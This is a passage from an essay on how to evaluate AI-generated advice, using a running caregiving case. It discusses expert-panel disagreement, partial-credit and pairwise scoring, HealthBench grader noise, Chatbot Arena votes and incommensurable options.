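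That calculation assumes that the experts' errors are independent, and a second panel can test whether the averages are reproducible. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second expert panel rescored 30 cases. Measured by either kappa or rank correlation, its agreement with the original panels was about 0.4 for the diagnosis, 0.3 for reasoning and safety, and below 0.2 for the list of alternative diagnoses. With only 30 cases, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a different panel could have ranked the answers quite differently.

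### Giving partial credit when experts split

Medical schools have an exam format, the script concordance test, in which marks reflect disagreement among panel members. The candidate reads about an uncertain situation, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and then a new piece of information. The candidate rates how the new information affects that option, from −2 (much weaker) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (much stronger). Panel members have already answered the same questions alone. The credit for each response is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular response. In an example from Fournier and colleagues, 15 members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. A candidate earns 1 for −2, 0.13 for −1, 0.07 for 0 and nothing for a positive response.

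The same formula can score Mara's replies. Suppose ten experts say which reply they would give her, and five choose A, four B, one D and none C. A then earns 5/5 and B 4/5. The evaluator could also ask each expert which replies a competent adviser could defend.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who would give this reply | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Credit | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Experts who call it defensible | 10 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

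This scoring handles the list better than the original rubric did, because few experts would choose to send D.

The credits measure popularity, though. B loses a fifth of a point because one fewer expert put it first, although nine of the ten would defend it. If one expert moved from A to B, the two replies would swap scores. The panel members would average 0.84, so a system could beat that average by predicting the most common answer. Advice that no expert thought of, such as the review of the father's medicines, would earn nothing unless the evaluator showed it to the panel.

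In a version closer to the original exam, respondents rate how a new fact changes an option. An item might read, "You are considering a six-month trial at her father's house, and then you learn that Mara has savings of £1,500, not £18,000. The trial becomes..." If seven experts choose −2 and three choose −1, an answer of −2 earns 1 and an answer of −1 earns 0.43. With paired variants of a case, this format tests whether a system adjusts its advice about as much as experienced advisers would.

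### Evidence and objections

Scores on these exams tend to rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4, compared with 64.9 for 105 students. In *Assessing decision-making skills with the Script Concordance Test (SCT)*, a German study, experts averaged 81.75 and one group of students 68.92, but the experts led partly because the scoring key was based on their own answers.

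In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) concluded that nobody should use this kind of scoring. They argued that partial credit makes the key logically inconsistent. For example, when a panel splits between −1 and +1, both answers earn credit, although the panelists disagree about whether the new fact helps or hurts. They also noted that reliability studies had generally ignored how much scores would change with a different panel. Their most damaging result came from an earlier exam's data, in which responses at the ends of the scale earned less credit on average. Candidates could therefore raise their scores by avoiding those responses, and someone who answered 0 every time would have beaten most of the real candidates.

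That exam had a panel of only eight. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) repeated the calculation for three exams with panels of 16, 21 and 42. A candidate who answered 0 throughout would have scored between 51.7 and 53.2, while real candidates averaged between 59.3 and 68.1. This is less alarming than the earlier result, but in one exam the strategy still matched the average for medical students who had answered honestly (51.6). It failed when 0 was the panel's most common answer on fewer than 7% of the questions. However, removing such questions means testing less often whether candidates can recognise that a fact is irrelevant, which is part of good judgment. Evaluators of AI advice should expect the same problem with systems that habitually give cautious answers.

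In 2025 Liam McCoy and colleagues used the format to test language models on 750 questions from ten medical datasets. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). In the first version, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o scored highest of four models, with 63.6%. The final version, published in the journal NEJM AI, covered ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 led with 67.8%, and models built for step-by-step reasoning matched or exceeded students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All these models are now well out of date.

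McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the gap to overconfidence, because the reasoning models chose −2 and +2 too often and seldom recognised that a fact made no difference. They may well be right, but Lineberry and colleagues had shown that the scoring gives less credit to extreme responses in general, so some of the gap may reflect a style of answering rather than poor judgment.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a later test that uses real emergency-room notes and avoids partial credit. Two physicians independently scored how each new finding affected up to five possible diagnoses, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. Their rankings of the diagnoses at the end of a case correlated at 0.77. The best model, GPT-5.2, correlated at 0.63 with the agreed ranking. Turning on extended reasoning did not significantly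 improve results.

The models did much better when the researchers gave them the physicians' reasons for each step. GPT-5.2's weighted kappa for judging new findings rose from 0.68 to 0.80. Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons may have helped partly by pointing to the most relevant diagnosis. In Mara's case, the equivalent would be telling a system that the sibling nearby matters most, and working that out is a large part of the judgment the evaluator wants to test.

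### Why physicians disagreed in HealthBench

OpenAI had 186 physicians check samples of the grading in HealthBench. They made 60,896 judgments, each on whether a particular reply in a conversation met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 items they judged. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and kappa is roughly 0.36.

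Borgohain and Mariathas then divided up the variance in the verdicts.

| Source of variance | Share | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

These are shares of the variation in verdicts, not of the disagreement between physicians. A criterion that nearly every reply meets adds to the 15.8%, even if the physicians never disagree about it. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement directly, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

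The physicians' specialties also explained little of the disagreement. No two of the 26 specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Software that compared the meaning of the texts could not predict which items physicians would disagree on. Physicians agreed most about clearly good replies, but this is partly arithmetic, because a reply that nearly everyone accepts necessarily has little disagreement.

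Missing information had a clearer effect. Other physicians had already labelled some of the conversations by the type of uncertainty they contained.

| Type of conversation | Items with a split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the share of items with one divided by the share without. They are 28.0/72.0, or 0.39, for missing context and 13.2/86.8, or 0.15, for the baseline, so the odds are about 2.55 times as high when context is missing. Reducible uncertainty is therefore associated with more disagreement, while irreducible uncertainty is not. This is a good reason to check a case for missing facts before concluding that the experts have different values. However, the labels account for only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement,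 and nobody tested whether adding the missing facts would remove the splits.

The result for genuine ambiguity may not carry over to advice like Mara's. The physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion, such as acknowledging uncertainty, and they can agree about that even when they would choose different treatments. Ten advisers who were given every fact might all agree that answer B admits what nobody knows and still disagree about whether she should take it.

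### Reading the results as a noise audit

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret their figures as a noise audit, an idea from *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. In a noise audit, an organisation gives the same cases to several professionals and measures how much their judgments vary. Level noise is a consistent difference in strictness between people. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. For example, one expert may be lenient in general but hard on any plan that costs someone a salary. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments from day to day.

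On this reading, the 2.4% is level noise and the 81.8% is pattern and occasion noise combined. Level noise isn't always low on a small panel. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 31 answers that four language models had all judged appropriate. One accepted 74% of them and the other 84%.

The 81.8% residual includes real differences between replies as well as noise. The statistical model has no term for the individual reply, so when physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference still counts towards the residual. Based on the overall rate of disagreement, such differences probably make up roughly a quarter of the residual.

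The remaining noise is hard to break down by source. 94.1% of the items had exactly two physician judges, so most splits are one against one, and nobody can tell which verdict is unusual. No physician judged the same item twice, so there is no way to separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that occasion noise is substantial and cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast tissue repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

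Even with better data, calling the variation "noise" would imply that it is unwanted. If one adviser consistently gives more weight to a daughter's independence than other advisers do, the difference will be counted as pattern noise. The term suits diagnosis, where there is a fact to get right, but in advice some of the variation is the reason a question has more than one acceptable answer.

### Telling error from legitimate difference

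An evaluator can find out which kind of disagreement a panel has by going back to its members. For Mara's panel, with five votes for A, four for B and one for D, the procedure might run as follows.

1. **Repeat some of the ratings.** A few weeks later, the experts judge the same replies again, mixed in with others. Suppose one person moves from A to B and another from B to A. They may have been careless, or they may find the two almost equally good, and a question about how strongly they prefer their choice should show which.
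2. **Ask for reasons.** One expert chose A because she thought Mara's savings would last only three months, not a year. The evaluator corrects this error and asks her to vote again. The expert who chose D says that nobody can recommend anything until someone has asked the father what he wants.
3. **Add the missing facts.** The evaluator tells the panel that the father would welcome his daughter and that her employer will hold her job for six months. Suppose the votes are now four for A and six for B, with none for D.
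4. **Ask whether the other answer is defensible.** If all ten experts say that it is, the remaining split comes from how they weigh Mara's income against her father's need for company. The evaluator should leave it alone.

Suppose instead that three of the experts who chose B call A inexcusable because the father would be alone at night. They disagree with their colleagues about how dangerous another fall would be. That is at least partly a factual question, so evidence about falls would help more than another round of voting.

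Adding facts also creates a new case. The vote for D showed that the original version left out the father's wishes. An AI responding well to that version would ask about them or make its recommendation depend on them, so the evaluator should keep the original votes alongside the later ones.

### Averaging the votes or keeping the split

After removing errors, the evaluator has to decide how to report the remaining disagreement. On the scale from 3 to −3, a reply could average 0 because all ten experts found it mediocre, or because five called the opposite decision inexcusable and five called this one inexcusable. Averaging makes sense when experts differ mostly because some made mistakes, such as in judging whether a reply explains the cost of care correctly. For the recommendation itself, the full spread of votes is more useful.

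Some test designers remove questions that divide the experts. For the Indonesian exam, the researchers kept a response only if at least 70% of the panel agreed on whether it was appropriate, and so dropped 176 of 588. A panel can meet this threshold while disagreeing about which response is best. Applied to the table of Mara's replies, the rule would accept A and B and reject C and D. But a rule that required 70% to agree on the best reply would remove her case altogether, along with most other requests for open-ended advice.

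How evaluators treat split votes can change a system's score considerably. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, models' first choices for difficult breast cancer cases matched those of an international expert panel 54% to 64% of the time. Agreement rose to between 77% and 89% when the researchers counted matches within the top two choices and left out questions with only two options. Some of that rise is automatic, because matching one of two choices is easier than matching a single one, so evaluators should choose the rule before seeing any scores.

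A panel of language models would be cheaper than one of human experts. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, Hudon, Phan and colleagues tried this for a script concordance test, and they conclude that models given course material can reliably simulate expert reasoning. However, they compared the models' answers with those of 25 students who had taken the same courses, not with those of human experts.

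Models also tend not to reflect disagreement among experts. In the pathology study, GPT-4 with its randomness turned off gave consistent answers to all 39 questions on which the human experts disagreed. İyigün, Dünki and colleagues, in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, found that models ranked proposals in roughly the same order as an expert panel but endorsed too many, so they could not reliably tell accepted proposals from contested ones. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator who wants to know where competent people disagree still needs to ask them.

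### Asking one answer to represent every reasonable view

A system could also preserve the split within its reply. Under "Overton" pluralism, a good answer presents the range of reasonable views instead of choosing one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions a society finds acceptable at a given time. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, measure how well an answer does this by its coverage of *m* reference perspectives on a question. Software pairs each view in the answer with the most similar reference perspective, using each perspective only once. If *c* perspectives are matched, coverage is *c*/*m*. The researchers also reward answers whose views differ from one another, so that repeating a view earns no extra reward.

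Suppose the experts' reasons in Mara's case reduce to five: her father's safety, his independence, her earnings, her duty to him and fairness between the siblings. D mentions all five and has a coverage of 1, while B mentions two and scores 0.4. Coverage has the same weakness as an additive rubric, because it rewards an answer simply for listing reasons.

Laying out the main positions is appropriate for some questions. Someone who asks whether adult children owe their parents care, for example, may want to compare several views and think it over. But Mara asked what she should do. A reply to her can respect the other views without covering them all, for instance by recommending B and adding that A would be better if she is close to a promotion. An evaluator could check for this by asking the experts who preferred A whether the reply treats their view fairly.

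Fu and colleagues built their reference list from perspectives that a language model had generated and people had reviewed, then had models add more until every situation had at least five. Some situations may not have five reasonable views, and a model that scores well may have learned to invent them. Advice can also be socially acceptable without being sound. Many people might find it acceptable to tell a daughter to resign at once, but none of the ten experts would defend it.

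### What panels miss

Experts with the same training can agree because they share the same blind spot. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* compared physicians with three language models on 44 cases about patients' autonomy, such as refusals of treatment. The physicians agreed well with one another (κ = 0.77), and so did the models (κ = 0.73). But each model's agreement with the physicians' consensus was poor to fair, from 0 to 0.32. Looking at only one group would not have revealed this disagreement.

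The researchers then adjusted the models to match the physicians, which raised the agreement to between 0.73 and 0.82. If the physicians share a bias, the models now share it too. Using a larger panel or averaging the ratings would not remove a shared bias. When every expert makes the same mistake about the same reply, the intraclass correlation goes up, because the mistake looks like a real difference between replies.

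The social workers on Mara's panel might underrate answer B because they mostly meet families whose arrangements have broken down. A second panel with a different background, such as people who have cared for a parent at home, may reveal this bias. If the two panels disagree, the evaluator can ask the questions about reasons, facts and defensibility again for the new disagreement.

An expert panel can't supply what only Mara knows. All ten experts read the same few sentences about her, so adding more experts wouldn't help. They don't know whether she and her father can spend a week in the same house without a quarrel, whether she likes her job, or whether her sibling keeps promises. An evaluator who works with real requests can interview the people who sent them and add their answers to the case. But some of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and Mara may not realise how much she dreads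 moving in until she reads a reply that recommends it.

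## Comparing answers in pairs

In pairwise comparison, an expert only has to say which of two answers is better. This may be easy even when the expert can't decide how many points each answer deserves. Nobody has to write criteria in advance, so the expert can reward a quality that no rubric mentions.

### Running a comparison

For Mara's case, the procedure could go as follows.

1. Remove anything that reveals where the replies came from, and give them all the same formatting.
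2. Show an expert two replies side by side, choosing at random which goes on the left, because some judges favour one position.
3. Ask a single question, such as "Which reply would you rather give Mara?"
4. Record the choice before the expert discusses it with anyone.

In a forced choice, the expert has to pick one of the two answers. Other designs add a button for a tie, and some add one for "both are bad".

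Suppose 20 experts vote on each of three pairs of answers. Answer A beats B by 11 votes to 9, D by 14 to 6, and C by 17 to 3. D had a perfect score on the original rubric, but most experts would rather give Mara a recommendation.

Reply A wins 42 of its 60 votes (70%). Reply B wins only 45% of its votes, but it was compared only with A, the strongest reply. Win rates therefore depend on the opponents, and an evaluator can raise a system's win rate by comparing it with weak opponents.

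### From votes to scores

The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which puts all the replies on one scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe its use in sports, psychology and the ranking of language models. Each reply *i* has a strength *γᵢ*, and the probability that it beats reply *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = *γᵢ*/(*γᵢ* + *γⱼ*) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*))),

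where *u* is the natural logarithm of *γ*. The log-odds of a win are then simply *uᵢ* − *uⱼ*, the difference between the two scores. For each of Mara's pairs taken alone, the evaluator can estimate this difference as the logarithm of wins divided by losses.

| Pair | Votes | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 11–9 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| A against D | 14–6 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| A against C | 17–3 | 5.67 | 1.73 |

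If A's score is 0, B gets −0.20, D −0.85 and C −1.73. These scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. B is 0.65 above D, so B should win about 66% of votes against it, or 13 out of 20. By the same calculation, D should beat C by about 14 to 6. An evaluator can rank many replies without comparing every pair, as long as some chain of comparisons connects them all. If the experts later compared B with D, and D won, no set of scores would reproduce all the votes, so the evaluator would use the scores that make the votes as a whole most probable.

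Twenty votes leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for A's share against B runs from 34% to 74%, so the experts may really prefer B. Even against D, the interval barely includes 50%.

The scores are also relative. Adding 5 to all four would not change any prediction, so the scores can't show whether A is excellent advice or the least bad of four poor replies.

### What a near-tie can mean

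A vote of 11 to 9 could come from at least three very different panels. The figures in the next table are invented.

| | Two good answers | Two bad answers | A divided panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A and a reworded A | C and another reply urging her to quit | A and B |
| Forced choice | 11–9 | 11–9 | 11–9 |
| With extra buttons | 2–1, 17 ties | 1–1, 18 "both bad" | 10–8, 2 ties |
| Experts who switch when they vote again | About 10 | About 10 | 1 or 2 |

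Forced choice produces the same score in all three situations. The extra buttons distinguish them, and so does asking the same experts to vote again, because experts who see no difference choose more or less at random, while those with firm views choose the same answer again. An evaluator who can do neither could ask each expert whether the losing answer is defensible.

Ranking systems often treat a tie as half a win for each side, which assumes that the two competitors are about equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two anonymous models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. Four rating systems generally predicted later votes, including draws, slightly better when they ignored earlier draws. Draws were about 1.4 times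 as likely on very easy questions as on others, with a similar increase for highly objective questions, but they were hardly more likely when the models had similar ratings. A tie may therefore depend more on the question than on how close the models are in quality. Highly subjective questions tended to produce a winner, so a decisive vote on advice doesn't necessarily mean that one answer is clearly better.

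Another weakness of the "both are bad" button is that people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. It assumes that a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below a personal threshold. Voters chose "both are bad" about 17% of the time on average, and for the same pair of models this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. People apparently became harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better.

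The increase also appeared among votes from the same network address, so new voters don't fully explain it. Chen and colleagues could remove most of it by subtracting the change they measured on other unchanged models. An evaluator who repeats Mara's test every year could do something similar by adding a few old replies each time. If the experts reject those more often too, their standard has probably risen.

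A single expert can also find two options nearly tied. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes indifference, where there is no strong reason for either option, from conflict, where there are strong reasons for both. It adds up the evidence for each option separately. Suppose an expert finds 0.42 in favour of A because of Mara's income and 0.40 in favour of B because her father needs company. The total is 0.82 and the difference is 0.02. If the same expert finds 0.02 in favour of a slightly clearer version of A and nothing in favour of the original, the difference is again 0.02, but the total is also only 0.02. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it cannot distinguish the conflict in the first case from the indifference in the second.

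In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Real experts might overuse this option to avoid hard choices. It still seems worth offering when experts compare advice, because knowing that an expert is torn is often more useful than an arbitrary vote.

### The law professors' study

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a large study of legal tutoring, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) used forced choice to have experts compare answers that require some judgment. They recruited 16 contracts professors from 14 US law schools, all of whom taught from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions that first-year students typically ask, and the researchers chose 40, divided equally among cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical disputes and policy.

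Each professor then answered ten questions written by colleagues, as if during office hours. They aimed to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and avoided research where possible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered the same questions, and NotebookLM had access to the casebook. The researchers told both systems to write answers of about 90 words, a length based on the professors' sample answers.

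In the last stage, the professors judged 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers, choosing the one they would rather give a student. They never saw their own answers, and the researchers randomised which answer appeared on the left. The professors could not declare a tie. The researchers argued that forced choices yield more information per vote, and that votes on equivalent answers would come out close to random. This is reasonable for equivalent answers, but a panel divided over values also produces near-random votes.

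On average, the AI answers won 75.33% of comparisons with professors' answers (75.92% for Gemini and 74.75% for NotebookLM). Individual professors won between 2.96% and 51.15% of their comparisons with the AI systems. All 16 judges preferred the AI answers overall, and the AI advantage was similar for all four types of question.

Judges could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning. On average across judges and answers, they flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of professors' answers. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%, so some did better than the AI systems and others did far worse.

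This is strong evidence that these professors preferred the AI answers to ones their colleagues wrote quickly, but it doesn't show how the systems would compare with professors who had an hour and access to a library. The professors who took part were also more likely to teach at top-ranked schools than the 60 the researchers invited. Google has since released much stronger models, and the researchers used an automated judge to rank some later systems.

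### Does agreement show a shared standard?

Salinas and colleagues also conclude that the votes reflect a shared professional standard and not just private taste. Sarath Sanga, a co-author, told Stanford University (2026) that two opposing arguments can both be good and that lawyers have a "latent professional standard" for judging them. If so, pairwise votes could measure quality in a field with no answer key, as evaluators of advice need to do.

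To test the idea, the researchers took pairs of Gemini and professor answers that at least two judges had seen. If a share *p* of the judges chose Gemini, they calculated the minimum possible agreement as |1 − 2*p*|. They reasoned that judges who shared only a general liking for AI answers would agree about this often. The judges actually agreed more often, about 77% of the time for policy, 68% for cases and statutes, and 65% for both doctrine and hypotheticals.

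The comparison proves very little, because observed agreement can never fall below that minimum. Suppose that ten professors judge a pair of answers and split five to five. There are 45 ways to pick two of the professors, and in 20 of them the two agree, so observed agreement is 44%, while the minimum is zero. If they split nine to one, observed agreement and the minimum are both 80%. Observed agreement therefore exceeds the minimum most when the professors are most divided, and not at all when nearly all of them agree.

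A fairer baseline is how often professors would agree if they voted independently. If each professor chose Gemini with a probability of 0.7592 regardless of the answers, two professors would agree 0.7592² + 0.2408² = 63% of the time. Actual agreement was barely higher for doctrine and hypotheticals, at 65%, but clearly higher for policy, at 77%, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4. The baseline and kappa are approximate because the win rate varies between questions, but the comparison suggests that the professors share a standard for policy answers to a moderate degree. There is much weaker evidence that they share one for hypotheticals.

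Another result supports the researchers better. Judges were more likely to choose a human answer when its author had done well with the other judges. This suggests that they agreed to some extent on which colleagues wrote good answers, as well as preferring AI.

A shared preference could still be partly a preference for style. Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of the text, and length was the only one that significantly increased an answer's chance of winning. Answers one standard deviation longer, on a logarithmic scale, had nearly twice the odds of winning. Answers that were easier to read or used more teaching devices, such as questions to the student, had lower odds. The AI answers won more often than all seven features together predicted, so length doesn't explain the whole advantage. But the features are crude, and some of the remaining advantage could come from a kind of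 polish they don't measure.

Short tutoring answers are also easier to compare than personal advice. Professors labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, and at most ten as having none. A student can ask why courts disfavour punitive damages without revealing anything about her family or savings, but Mara has to share such details. She will also have to live with the results of the recommendation.

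### Reddit advice and AI replies

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Mara's situation. The study, presented at the CHI conference in 2026, used 50 selected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. Each post had four replies: the top-rated comment, another highly rated one, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

The judges were 161 people recruited online who worked in teaching, human resources, coaching, counselling or similar jobs. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but acknowledge that the term may not strictly apply. They had relevant everyday experience of giving advice, though few may have been specialists in the problems they read about. Each judged two posts, rating the anonymous replies separately before ranking all four. A ranking of four replies gives six pairwise results, so the researchers could calculate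 how often each source beat the others.

The judges ranked the replies twice, first by overall effectiveness and then by how much the person would benefit from following the advice for several months. Both AI models ranked above both kinds of Reddit comment each time, and their lead was larger in the second ranking.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 ranked almost equally overall. GPT-4o ranked higher for long-term benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the separate ratings, GPT-4o scored slightly higher on effectiveness, clarity, support, tailoring and willingness to ask again, and judges also found it more focused on pleasing the person. The researchers conclude that better results on general benchmarks don't automatically bring better advice. That warning is sensible, but the rankings provide little evidence for it. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because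 OpenAI has released several newer models.

Length may have helped the AI replies here too. In the 25 posts that the researchers reused for a second study, the top Reddit comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies averaged 191. A language model edited both kinds of reply, either on its own or following suggestions from the first group of judges, and a new group of 49 judges ranked the edited versions. Reddit comments that the model had edited on its own grew to an average of 317 words and came first for overall effectiveness, but the edited GPT-4o replies came first for long-term benefit.

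The wording of the question can change which reply wins. An evaluator who asks "Which reply is better?" leaves each judge to decide whether that means more comforting, more thorough or more likely to work. In Mara's case, the evaluator would be wise to ask separately which reply an expert would give her today and which would leave her better off in a year, and to publish both questions with the results.

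Nobody in the study followed the advice, so Kumar and colleagues measured only the long-term benefit that judges expected. They also didn't ask the people who had written the posts, whose preferences may differ from those of outside judges. The blinding was also incomplete. When asked afterwards, judges identified AI replies far more often than they mistook human ones for AI, and some may have recognised the AI replies while voting.

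### When preferences go round in a circle

A single scale works only if preferences fit on it. Suppose a different panel of 20 compares answer A, answer B and the reply advising Mara to have a doctor review her father's medicines before anyone changes jobs.

| Experts | Main concern | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Lasting help for the father | A | B | Review |
| 7 | No strangers in his house | B | Review | A |
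| 6 | Mara's income | Review | A | B |

A beats B by 13 to 7, B beats the review by 14 to 6, and the review beats A by 13 to 7. No answer is best overall, although each expert ranks the three consistently. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this cycle. As Fang and colleagues explain, it assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats the review, then A must beat the review at least as often as B does, and at least as often as A beats B. Fitted to these votes, the model would give the three answers nearly equal scores and predict a nearly even split in every comparison, so a reader would see the answers as interchangeable and miss the experts' clear and opposing priorities.

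One person's choices can also form a cycle. An expert who always chose the reply that did better on two of the three concerns would make the same choices as this panel. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of how developers train models on human preferences, says such cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. Language models produce them too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's cycles can come from several competing rankings, so evaluators shouldn't dismiss them as noise around a single ranking.

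Statisticians can look for hidden groups of raters by fitting a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, one for each group. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the different types of rater, and that rankings of three or more replies are needed. Each expert can easily rank all four replies to Mara, and the evaluator can then see who disagrees with whom and ask why. However, a full ranking forces each expert to be consistent, so it would hide any circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

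### Answers that resist ranking

Even when comparisons don't run in a circle, it may be impossible to rank two good answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, and they call options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

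In Mara's case, an evaluator can take an expert who can't choose between A and B and offer an improved A in which the paid carer charges £10 a month less. If the expert had found A and B equally good, even this small saving should make them prefer the improved A to B. If they judge the new A better than the old one but still can't choose between the new A and B, no set of scores can represent those judgments. B would need the same score as both versions of A, but the new version has to score higher than the old one.

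*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) stresses that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between the goals behind them. Income and time with a father may have no common unit, but every expert could still rank A above a plan worse on both. So the experts can easily reject C, even though they struggle to compare A and B.

Not all philosophers accept that incommensurable options exist. Some argue that one option really is better but we know too little to tell which. Others think that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", with borderline cases. Ruth Chang proposes a fourth relation between comparable options, being "on a par", in which neither is better and they are not equal. For Wlodek Rabinowicz, two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. His account fits the idea of an acceptable set especially well, because it allows one competent adviser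 to defend A and another to defend B without either being mistaken.

Evaluators don't have to take a side in this debate, but their choice of voting method can commit them to one by accident. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that forced choices rule out "incomparable" as an answer and can make a fully rational person look inconsistent. An expert who chooses A on Monday and B on Friday may have been careless, or may have had equally defensible reasons each time. For Mara, reporting A and B together at the top would be more accurate than ranking A first based on two votes.

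### What the votes reward and leave out

Pairwise comparison works well for detecting quality that people recognise but find hard to itemise. The experts can prefer A to D without a criterion that penalises lists, and can recognise the value of the medicines review even if nobody had thought of it before. They can also reward a reply for putting the most important point first, which barely affects the score under an additive rubric.

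Experts who are free to decide what makes a reply better can reward confidence, smooth writing and length. To check for the effect of length, an evaluator could have an editor shorten the winning reply without removing any advice, then repeat the comparison with new experts. If A beats D by 14 to 6 at full length but loses when shortened, much of its lead came from the extra words.

A vote also doesn't show why an expert chose an answer. One expert might choose A because it protects Mara's income, and another because they mistakenly believe she has no savings, but both votes count the same. A one-sentence explanation with each vote would help, although it would take time. Salinas and colleagues made comments optional and asked the professors to write only a few so that they could finish in two hours.

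Rare harm barely changes a win rate. Suppose a system normally wins 75% of its comparisons, but one reply in 100 contains dangerous advice and always loses. Its win rate falls only to 74.25%. Even with 2,918 independent votes, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points, so the evaluator would probably never notice the drop. Judges may also miss the danger, or choose the dangerous reply because the alternative is worse. Evaluations of advice therefore need a separate harm flag, like the one in the law study, and enough high-stakes cases to make the flag useful.

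Flanigan and Si show that comparing answers one decision at a time can completely miss a person's wish for equal treatment, because what equal treatment requires in one case depends on what happens in the others. A system that gives answer A to sons and answer B to daughters could therefore win every comparison, and no one could detect the pattern from the votes.

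## Asking users which advice they prefer

Suppose an evaluator shows answers A and C to 20 people who are deciding how to care for an ageing parent, and asks which they prefer. Twelve choose C, which warmly urges Mara to quit her job at once, and eight choose A, which suggests she keep working, with part-time leave and paid care. The experts preferred A by 17 to 3. Twenty votes are too few to show that most people in this position prefer C, since the 95% confidence interval for C's share runs from 39% to 78%. But a gap this wide between users and experts would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

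### What the person asking can judge

Mara is the best judge of some things, such as whether she understood a reply and whether she likes her job, which the expert panel could not know. If she finds reply A cold or its plan for paid care confusing, she may ignore it even if its advice is sound.

Mara is a poor judge of what a reply leaves out. She won't notice that C doesn't mention unpaid leave unless she already knows she could ask for it. Her decision will also affect her father and sibling, but they don't rate the replies. And she rates the reply before she sees how her decision turns out, when resigning may feel like a relief and £18,000 still looks like a lot of money.

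Legal advice shows the problem clearly, because clients can't check whether much of it is right. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) describes three experiments in which 288 lay people in total read advice on traffic, planning and property law, written by either lawyers or a language model. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers', and a second experiment replicated this. When they knew the source, the difference was not significant. In the third experiment, participants could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance (0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

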